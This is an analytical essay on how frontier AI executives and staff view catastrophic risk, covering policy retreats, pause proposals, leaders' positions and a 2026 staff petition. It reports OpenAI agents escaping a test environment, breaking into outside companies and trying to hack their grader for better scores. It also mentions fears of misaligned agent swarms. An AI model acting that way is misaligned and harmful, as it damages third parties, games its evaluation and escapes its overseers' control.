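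Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 pledge also had an exception, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless competitor were about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic broadened this exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Until 2026, Anthropic promised strong safeguards but reserved the right to weaken them if competitors did not match them. Under the 2026 version, it promises fewer safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

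Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could probably not meet the strictest security requirements alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

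Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came round to it. They thought the old pledge gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, and that being honest about constraints was better than retaining a promise the company would not follow. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments.

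According to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges. The reviewers found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier commitments on when it would pause, and that OpenAI's updated framework "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors". They said only that Meta had backslid on its pause commitments. OpenAI had added its clause about competitors in April 2025, before Anthropic's retreat. But Anthropic had the most detailed framework and the strongest reputation for caution, and one reviewer thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

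### The summer of 2026

On 4 June 2026, less than four months after dropping its promise to pause alone, Anthropic called for a global system that could temporarily suspend frontier development, provided that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, and warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human involvement. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, compared the proposal to being able to take your foot off the gas and put it on the brake.

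On 8 June OpenAI proposed an international body that could "slow frontier development if necessary". It had called for a similar body in 2023, an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hassabis had also said, at the World Economic Forum's 2026 meeting, that he would support a pause. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* reports that OpenAI expected recursive self-improvement by March 2028 and treated it as a goal, whereas Anthropic thought it plausible but uncertain and openly warned of loss of control.

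All of these endorsements had conditions. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that a pause would begin only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to stop first, and none defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

In July, models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted against outside organisations. The OpenAI case had the clearest effect on a chief executive's public statements. On 21 July the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies to try to score better on the test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma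 as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for what the models could do, by which he meant slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. He also told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped word a staff petition calling for the same. In May 2025, by contrast, he had wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

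### Do the companies act as if they believed it?

The Future of Life Institute concluded in its July index that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". It said leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassured the public about safety while their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation were at odds with those assurances. It considered stated commitments an unreliable guide to what a company does. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

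The reviewers worked mostly from public documents and from evidence gathered up to 3 June, before the July incidents. They were also not a neutral sample of experts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Reviewers with those concerns will probably find most companies' conduct inadequate. The reviewers' evidence about particular companies is more useful than their overall grades.

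Continuing to build AI does not by itself show that an executive's warnings are insincere. Suppose two developers both believe the race is dangerous. Each would prefer that both slow down, but expects that if it slows alone, the other will take the lead and the danger will remain. Both therefore keep building, as they would if they saw no danger. Anthropic defended its new policy with essentially this argument, adding that if some developers slowed alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

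Lobbying is a better test, because a law would bind competitors too. A company that fears both catastrophe and falling behind has good reason to want strict rules for everyone. Williams and Freund use this argument to criticize Anthropic. They agree with the company that the problem is one of collective action, but say it campaigns for regulation less than its own reasoning suggests it should.

By this test, Anthropic still does better than the others. The institute's reviewers found its engagement on policy generally positive, and found OpenAI and Google DeepMind more hostile to safety regulation. OpenAI opposed SB 53, a California law that makes large developers publish safety frameworks, and the reviewers criticised its connection to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict AI rules. They called Google DeepMind "largely uncooperative on policy", despite Hassabis's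 public statements. Musk personally supported SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but xAI has been largely silent on other policy. Opposition to a particular bill is weaker evidence than it looks, since a company may think the bill is badly written. That excuse is less convincing for OpenAI, because SB 53 mostly requires transparency.

Companies have made some real sacrifices. Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the damage it could do to other people's software, and didn't release a version to the public until June, with more safeguards. Earlier that year, it lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its models, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. OpenAI stopped training after the July breach. Anthropic's two decisions are good evidence that it takes misuse seriously,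 but weaker evidence of whether it expects to lose control of its models. OpenAI's decision is more directly relevant to loss of control, though it came after the harm was done.

Spending is the hardest evidence to use. Outsiders can see roughly how much the companies invest in computing, but not how much they spend on safety. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges, for example, that companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could promise a minimum level of staff or money for its safety goals, which its new policy does not do. Even complete accounts might not show how much executives fear AI, because one who fears it may still spend heavily on building it if he thinks careful people should build it first.

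### Why else might they say it?

Some of the warnings are too old to have been advertising. Musk was calling AI an existential threat in 2014, and Altman published a blog post about machine intelligence as something to fear in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed and when neither man had a language model to sell. This is the best evidence that their alarm was originally sincere, though they may have changed their minds since, and Altman says he has changed his about regulation.

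Critics still see marketing in the recent warnings, but marketing poorly explains the whole record. Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, described the June talk of a slowdown as "pre-IPO marketing" meant to answer a public backlash. Yet Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the technology had never worried him. Both companies make enormous sums from AI. If talk of extinction helped to sell it, more of the companies selling it would presumably join in. Altman also became more cheerful as ChatGPT grew to 500 million weekly users by his second testimony.

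Marcus's remark about the share offerings is better supported. Anthropic and OpenAI each announced in early June that they had filed preliminary papers to sell shares to the public, around the time they endorsed a conditional pause. Endorsing a pause with conditions that nobody expects to be met soon does not hurt investors and makes the company look responsible. A firm promise to stop alone would have worried investors far more, and Anthropic had withdrawn its promise in February. But the timing also fits the companies' own explanation, that AI was by then doing a large share of their programming, and OpenAI had already proposed an international body three years earlier.

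David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win rules that would sideline its competitors, and LeCun has argued much the same. Licensing could have that effect, and Altman asked for it when OpenAI was ahead of nearly everyone. But he wanted licenses only for models above a capability threshold, and Anthropic's policy asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. OpenAI then turned against prior approval while it was still one of the leaders and would have gained from a barrier to entry. This looks more like an attempt to avoid rules than to impose them on others.

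These motives can coexist, since an executive may sincerely fear a catastrophe and still time his warnings to suit his company's financial interests. Amodei has issued much the same warnings under two administrations, one of which disliked them, so they are fairly good evidence of what he believes. Altman's two testimonies each suited the senators he was addressing, so they are poor evidence of how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. His change of tone in July 2026 is more credible because it followed a breach by OpenAI's models, and the company stopped training in response.

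## What do the companies' leaders disagree about now?

On 12 September 2026, days after former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the whole industry to slow down. Within about ten days, most of the other leading executives had said publicly whether they agreed. Executives had usually given their views on risk separately, to senators or interviewers. Because they were now responding to the same proposal, it is easier to tell what they disagree about.

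### Amodei's plan

In January, Amodei wrote that even a substantial slowdown was untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones stopped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons why he now wanted a slowdown. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, and he feared that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the July breach by OpenAI's agents, whose targets included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack into the "grader" that was scoring them.

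The breach did little damage, but Amodei thought more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote that similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, and that every company should act as if the breach had been its own.

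Pacing would mean that companies took enough time to make each model safe and outsiders confirmed it. Anthropic committed to the plan's first step, which is to let independent evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its staff. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Governments would help them because some coordination between competitors is legally difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

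The plan depends on researchers using the extra time well. Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. Studying misalignment in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believed one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Someone who thinks alignment research is short of good ideas rather than time would expect much less from a slowdown.

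### The replies

Altman agreed almost at once. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and would give evaluators the same access. A few days earlier, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press survey of the executives' positions. Altman added that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

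Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX, reposted the essay and wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details needed work but the direction was correct. At Microsoft, Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of evaluators inside companies, but objected to a handful of companies leading the effort. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shared the aim of developing advanced AI safely but criticised the way Anthropic treats its models.

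Mark Zuckerberg declined to join. On 15 September he wrote that every company already has the responsibility, incentive and ability to train its models safely at its own pace. Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejected the idea more bluntly. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes him as saying in a television interview that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. In October, Fortune quoted Yann LeCun as having "zero concerns" about extinction.

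Huang and LeCun are prominent sceptics, but neither speaks for a company at the centre of the dispute. Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips most developers use to train their models, so it gains when they all build faster. LeCun has left Meta to start his own company. Among the heads of large American developers, only Zuckerberg clearly opposes a coordinated slowdown.

Mistral's leaders have been sceptical for longer. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, told the New York Times in 2024 that "the whole A.G.I. rhetoric is about creating God", and that as an atheist he did not believe in AGI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can.) He was more concerned that American companies' models would shape how people in other countries understand the world. He said this two years before the breach of July 2026, so it is weak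 evidence of what he thinks now.

| Leader | Company | Stated chance, or nearest equivalent | Hazard named | Remedy favoured | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 25% that things go very badly (2025); "very small" if people choose well (2026) | AI that builds its successors; swarms of misaligned agents; misuse | Slower progress, evaluators inside companies, new laws | September and November 2026 |
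| Sam Altman | OpenAI | No figure | Loss of human control; AI that improves itself | Slower progress, mandatory national rules | September 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Above zero and probably not negligible (2025) | Threats to national security | A standards body that the industry pays for | 2026 |
| Elon Musk | xAI | 10–20% (2024) | AI "going bad" | A slowdown; competitors test each other's models | Summer and September 2026 |
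| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | No figure | Agents that disobey their users; a poor balance of power | Each company acts alone, under pressure from customers and courts | September 2026 |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | No figure | AI outside human control; a few companies in charge | Pacing, with many countries and fields involved | September 2026 |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Microsoft AI | No figure; control is an "immense challenge" | Loss of control, made worse by treating models as people | Regulation and standards bodies | September 2026 |
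| Arthur Mensch | Mistral | Does not believe in AGI | American firms' cultural influence | Rules for products rather than for models | 2023–2024 |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | 0% that the world ends in 2030 | Unsafe products | Engineering and existing law | September 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | His own company; formerly Meta | "Zero concerns" about extinction | A few companies controlling AI (2023) | Open research | October 2026 |

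### Does the hazard exist, and how likely is it?

LeCun and Musk disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity. Mensch probably agrees with LeCun, since most accounts of how AI could cause extinction involve a kind of system that Mensch does not expect anyone to build.

Huang and Amodei are closer than their language suggests. Huang's estimate of zero was a response to talk of the world ending by 2030, which Amodei's essay did not predict. That estimate doesn't cover smaller disasters, such as a botnet that does hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. Huang also said that concerns about AI safety were legitimate, and that scaring people was unnecessary. But he does not take the public warnings at face value, and has called the worries "made up" (Martindale, 2026, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*).

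The probabilities are hard to compare even where leaders have given them. Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent was for AI going bad. Amodei told an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Neither description includes a death toll or a date. Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that the chance was above zero and probably not negligible, but gave no number.

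In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) argues that such percentages sound scientific but are not backed by data. She was criticising an Anthropic researcher's estimate, but the point applies to the executives too. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, whereas an executive who estimates the chance of extinction is reporting a degree of worry. The gap between Musk's figure and Amodei's is therefore too small to mean much, though both men express more worry than LeCun, who expressed "zero concerns".

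In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a set probability of disaster. He wrote that the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices could make it very small. This is compatible with his earlier estimate of 25 per cent if that figure was a forecast of what people will do and the later claim describes what they could achieve. On this view, two leaders could agree completely about the technology and still give different estimates of the risk because one has more faith in the companies.

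### Which hazard matters most?

The leaders use "misaligned" to mean different things. Zuckerberg wrote that people will not want agents "that are misaligned with them", meaning agents that do not do what their users ask. Amodei also worries about agents that harm people other than their users. A model that obeys a criminal perfectly is aligned in Zuckerberg's sense, and the result is misuse. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computers to finish its user's task faster is harder to classify in that sense, since the user might never find out or might not mind.

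Zuckerberg shares one of Amodei's main worries, that a race to build self-improving AI is dangerous. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports him saying that companies should put most of their computing power into serving people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement". Zuckerberg thinks a company can deal with the danger by deciding how to use its own computers, while Amodei wants a limit that also binds the company's competitors.

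Some leaders worry at least as much about who will control AI as about whether anybody can. Zuckerberg said the key to a good future was "maintaining the right balance of power". LeCun argued in 2023 that alarm about extinction would lead to rules that left a few companies in control. Nadella has both concerns. He said AI that is not under human control is not worth pursuing, and that the effort to control it must involve many countries and fields, including academia. Amodei's main fear about who controls AI is that authoritarian states will build the strongest AI first.

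If four or five companies agreed on how fast AI may advance, they might reduce the chance of losing control of it, but would also gain a good deal of power over everybody else. Nadella and Amodei could disagree about such an arrangement even if they agreed exactly on the danger of misaligned AI.

Suleyman and Amodei have a narrower dispute. Both fear losing control of AI, but Suleyman believes that Anthropic, the company that warns most about this risk, increases it by treating Claude too much like a person. He wrote in an essay that controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity is hard enough already.

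### Will ordinary engineering solve it?

Huang regards AI safety as an engineering problem. He wants companies to spend more of their engineers' effort on safety and verification, and he calls the choice between speed and safety a false one, because "you could definitely have both at the same time". Altman disagrees that the choice is false. He said that monitoring models and preparing safety cases (arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) have significant costs, and that progress should be slower than it could be because of them.

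The trade-off depends partly on what goes wrong. Better engineering often makes a product both safer and more useful, as when a coding assistant stops inventing functions that do not exist. But testing a finished model for two more months delays its release. Huang accepts that companies should sometimes delay a release. He said a company that notices its product is unsafe should stop and fix it, and that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". So he and Amodei mostly disagree about whether a company will notice a problem in time, and whether it will stop when its competitors do not.

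Amodei is also optimistic about engineering in the long run. He believes that careful training, better methods of looking inside models, and a willingness to hold a model back can keep AI under control. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the companies closely, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this rather than arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems. He thinks Amodei has to believe the same of future systems, since nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of building powerful AI to show others how to do it carefully.

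The criticism is fair, because success with current models is limited evidence about models that can outwit the people testing them. Suleyman gives this difficulty more weight. He told an interviewer on 18 September that controlling advanced AI would be a very large challenge and that the industry should not build something it cannot control. Amodei has set a similar condition. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but did not say what evidence would convince him.

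### Do customers and courts already reward safety?

Zuckerberg gave the fullest argument that companies can manage without a coordinated slowdown. He said customers will not want agents that ignore their instructions, so a company that builds badly aligned agents will lose business to one that builds better ones. Companies also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. In his view, a careful company can therefore protect itself by taking the time it needs, whatever its competitors do.

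Zuckerberg's evidence was Meta's AI agent, Muse, which the company held back for several months over safety and security concerns before launching it in September. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe*). He was presumably criticizing companies that offer to slow down only if others do too.

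The argument has a good deal of truth, because much of what researchers call misalignment is also a product defect. A programmer who catches a model rewriting a test to pass it will be annoyed and may cancel the subscription. Amodei relies on market forces too, but he thinks job applicants matter more than customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies soon become much more interested in the practices.

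Economists' standard reply is that buyers do not pay for harms that fall on others. Suppose delaying a model by three months would cost its developer $200 million and cut the chance of a serious accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The accident would cost the developer's customers $1 billion and everyone else $100 billion. On average, the delay would save the customers $10 million and everyone else $1 billion. Society would gain far more than the $200 million cost, but customers have reason to reward the developer for only about $10 million of that gain.

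Liability is supposed to close this gap by making the developer pay for harm to outsiders. In the example, a developer that expected to pay for all the damage would save about $1.01 billion on average by waiting, so it would wait. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If the most it could pay were $15 billion, waiting would save it only $150 million on average, and it would do better to release the model. Victims must also show that this company's model caused the damage and, under many rules, that the company was careless, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue.

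Amodei accepts part of Zuckerberg's case. He wants to keep existing liability law at full strength, and wrote that complying with a new AI law should not protect a company from being sued. But he doesn't think liability is enough by itself. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, and says that with liability alone "the incentives do not line up". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives, is more pessimistic about markets. He thinks a few companies racing for customers and investors without restraint are likely to produce the worst possible outcomes.

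The July breach is a difficult case for the market argument. The victims were not the agents' users, and OpenAI was still testing the agents, so no customer had chosen them over a competitor's product. Customers also cannot reject a powerful model that a company uses only internally to build the next one. But OpenAI paused training after the breach, which suggests that companies sometimes respond without pressure from buyers.

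We can learn little from Muse about this kind of case. An agent that acts on a customer's behalf can hurt that customer, for instance by leaking a password, and a company's own interests coincide most closely with public safety when its customers are the ones at risk. The delay is good evidence that Meta will make some sacrifice to protect its users, but much weaker evidence that Meta, or anyone else, would accept a similar delay to prevent harm to strangers.

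### Who should act?

Zuckerberg and Huang would leave the decision to each company, and Huang said "we don't need any new laws". Altman, Amodei and Suleyman all want regulation. Altman's company has also offered to work with other developers whether or not governments support it. Suleyman said that regulation was not a nasty word, and that he wanted standards bodies to involve industry, the public and Congress.

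Supporters of a slowdown also disagree about who should evaluate models. Musk doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can judge whether a model is ready for release. He would give competitors a week or two to examine it, because they know what to look for and have a motive to keep each other honest. But a competitor gains from delaying a good model as well as from exposing a dangerous one. Hassabis prefers a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation funded by American brokers and supervised by a federal agency. He thinks the industry would probably have to fund the body so that it could afford expert staff and large-scale tests.

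Karpf accepts that the race is dangerous but does not want Amodei to decide how fast it goes. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreed slowdown might well help whoever is ahead when it begins, and Amodei presents it as a way for developers to do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. This is a good argument for letting somebody else write the rules, though it does not make Amodei's reasons for a slowdown wrong.

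Huang suspects that the companies want to escape existing laws rather than submit to new ones. Amodei's November essay is evidence against this on liability. Huang has a stronger case on competition law, because Amodei wants government support for forms of coordination that companies might not legally be able to arrange themselves.

Competition law also makes Zuckerberg's refusal harder to interpret. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic and three other developers, claiming that the push for pacing was an illegal agreement not to improve their products. Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, notes that Zuckerberg's reasons closely match the plaintiffs' argument, and that neither Meta nor Microsoft is a defendant. Zuckerberg published his reasons three days before the lawsuit, so he was not responding to it. Still, a cautious lawyer might have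 advised him to say much the same thing even if he privately shared Amodei's fears.

At the White House on 29 September, Meta, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that includes internal and external audits, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Signing it did not require Zuckerberg to give up his view that each company should look after its own models, or Altman to stop asking for mandatory rules.

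## Do staff share their leaders' views of the risk?

The best evidence of staff views is *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that employees of several AI companies published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that the leading developers believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control them. They added that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

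The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford, a policy analyst who had talked to many of them: "they don't want a pause". The petition gives no probability of disaster and does not mention extinction. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to kill everyone if companies build it soon, disliked the vagueness for the same reason. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean a model that breaks out of a test or machines that replace humanity.

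A copy of the signatory list from the day of publication has 1,134 signatures: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta, and 18 from Microsoft, Amazon and smaller developers such as Thinking Machines, including one anonymous signatory from Mistral. The total reached 1,273 two days later, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). By then the signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence.

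xAI was the most obvious absence among the American developers. Nobody from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot appears to have signed either, but that is weak evidence of what their staff believe. The petition was addressed to the US government, and an engineer in Hangzhou would have had little reason to sign it and some reason not to.

### How many signed at each company?

Anthropic has far fewer employees than Google, so the raw counts understate the difference between them. Andrew Trask, a machine-learning researcher whose figures thezvi reprints, counted the signatures again that evening and divided them by the number of people who gave each company as their employer on LinkedIn:

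signing rate = signatures ÷ employees

For Anthropic this gives 546 ÷ 5,567, or 9.8 per cent. The result depends heavily on the headcount, and the published figures for OpenAI differ by a factor of more than two. LinkedIn showed 10,473 people, which may include contractors and people who have left without updating their profiles. *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, 2026), an organisation chart that The Information last updated on 16 July, gives roughly 4,500. That may be too low, since *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) reported in March that the company was hiring very fast. The estimates for Anthropic are closer together, with Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* giving roughly 5,000 in June, compared with the 5,567 used here.

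| Company | Signatures, evening of 28 July | Headcount | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 (LinkedIn) | 9.8% |
| Anthropic | 546 | about 5,000 (Mentat) | 10.9% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 (LinkedIn) | 3.3% |
| OpenAI | 350 | about 4,500 (Palazzolo) | 7.8% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 (LinkedIn, Google DeepMind only) | 1.9% |

Anthropic's rate is about three times OpenAI's using the LinkedIn figures, but only about 1.4 times using the others. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but Anthropic's rate is probably higher, because OpenAI would need to have had fewer than about 3,600 employees for its rate to match, and no published figure is that low.

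Google's rate is the least reliable. Trask divided his count by the staff of Google DeepMind, but some of the people he counted work elsewhere in Google, including a security chief in its cloud business. The rate for DeepMind alone must therefore be somewhat below 1.9 per cent. The rate for the whole of Google, which employs well over 150,000 people, would be about 0.1 per cent, and Meta's would be similarly small. These whole-company rates mean very little because most people at the two companies are not involved in building AI models.

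A rate for research staff alone would be much more informative, but none of the companies publishes its research headcount. Job titles do not help much in identifying the researchers who signed, because a large share of the signatories at Anthropic and OpenAI call themselves "member of technical staff" or give no title. The list also includes recruiters, salespeople and a lawyer. Researchers probably signed at a higher rate than their colleagues. For example, if four-fifths of Anthropic's signatories but only half of its employees were technical staff, about 16 per cent of its technical staff would have signed. thezvi also noticed that the organisers seemed to have concentrated on senior people, who signed at well above the average rate.

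### What does a signature show?

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the petition. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed it. Anthropic employees who signed were publicly agreeing with him, and may have felt some pressure to do so. Google and Meta employees had no such backing from their leaders. This difference, rather than what staff think about AI, could explain part of the gap in signing between Anthropic and Google.

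Fear of the employer would have the opposite effect, and anonymity only partly removes that fear. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 withheld their names from the public list. Some may have worried about their managers, but others may have wanted to avoid online abuse, or been foreign workers who were nervous about petitioning the American government. The count also leaves out people who were too worried to sign even anonymously.

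Not signing is even harder to interpret. About nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign on the first day, but that doesn't mean they are all unconcerned. Many may not have heard of the petition by that evening. Others may have agreed with Soares that it was too weak, or disliked the idea of giving any government control over the technology.

People also signed for quite different reasons, even within one company. Seventy of them left public comments on the first day, all in a personal capacity. At Anthropic, Jeremy Hadfield wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell wrote that building things smarter than people without knowing how to control them was "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Another colleague, Francesca Surraco, was also concerned about jobs, democracy and the environment, and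 wanted binding regulation immediately.

At Google, Danny Sawyer feared that an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one that governments improvised in a crisis. Swante Scholz worried that Google was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. At OpenAI, Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced, whereas Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

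People disagree widely about catastrophic risk within the companies as well as between them. Hadfield and Edwards-Appell work for the same employer and signed the same statement, but they seem to disagree about the present danger at least as much as Altman and Amodei do.

### Would a survey do better?

An outside researcher could avoid most of these problems by surveying a random sample of staff from each company's payroll, asking everyone the same questions and keeping individual answers confidential. If 300 people at a company answered, the result would usually be within about six percentage points of the true share of staff who expected a catastrophe, provided that those who refused did not hold very different views. Nobody appears to have published such a survey of frontier developers' staff.

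Several surveys have covered AI researchers in general. The largest is probably *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 10 per cent or more. The median answer was 5 per cent for two versions of the question and 10 per cent for a third, which asked specifically about people failing to control advanced AI.

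These results are good evidence that serious concern is common among people who understand the technology, including many who do not work for a company that might profit from sounding alarmed. They also show how much answers can depend on the wording of the question.

The survey of AI conference authors cannot substitute for a survey of the companies' staff. The researchers answered in October 2023, long before AI wrote most of the leading companies' code, and only about 15 per cent of the people contacted took part. Frontier developers' employees see unreleased models and incidents that outsiders do not, often own shares in their employer, and chose to work there. These differences from the average conference author could push their estimates in either direction. A survey of the whole field also cannot show whether Anthropic's staff worry more than Meta's.

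### Staff and their own chief executives

Meta has the clearest public disagreement between staff and their chief executive. No Meta employee signed the extinction statement in 2023. In July 2026 Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the petition. So did Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research; Summer Yue, the director of alignment and risk; and several people who test Meta's models for dangerous capabilities. Zhao commented that AI was advancing at a rate society might not be ready for and would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks". Seven weeks later, Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown.

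Their positions are partly compatible. The petitioners asked for tools that governments and companies might one day use, and Song called pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary. A person could support research on those tools and still oppose Amodei's plan. But Zhao and Zuckerberg appear to disagree about competition. Zhao and the other signatories agreed that it puts every company under intense pressure not to slow down alone, while Zuckerberg wrote that each company has the incentive and the ability to go at its own pace.

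At xAI, any disagreement would run the other way, with staff less worried than Musk. He has warned about AI for longer than almost any other executive, but none of his staff signed the petition. They may have felt less free to sign than employees elsewhere, or the organisers may have had few contacts there. Turnover may also have played a part. Wayt reports in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers left after SpaceX bought the company, and that Meta and Thinking Machines hired some of them.

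OpenAI's leaders and the staff who signed held similar views in July. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, both signed, and Altman was also calling for pacing. Some staff were more pessimistic than the company's official statement, which referred to a need to slow down "at some point in the future". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive. Geoff Penington, a colleague who also signed, said that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now rather wished it were harder.

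How much staff worry about the risk may depend as much on their seniority as on their employer. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who signed the petition, says that senior staff worry more than junior ones. Senior people are prominent among the signatories, which fits his remark, but they also have less to fear from speaking out, and the organisers seem to have approached them first. If Marks is right, judging by the companies' best-known researchers would overstate how worried the average employee is.

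### What people said when they left

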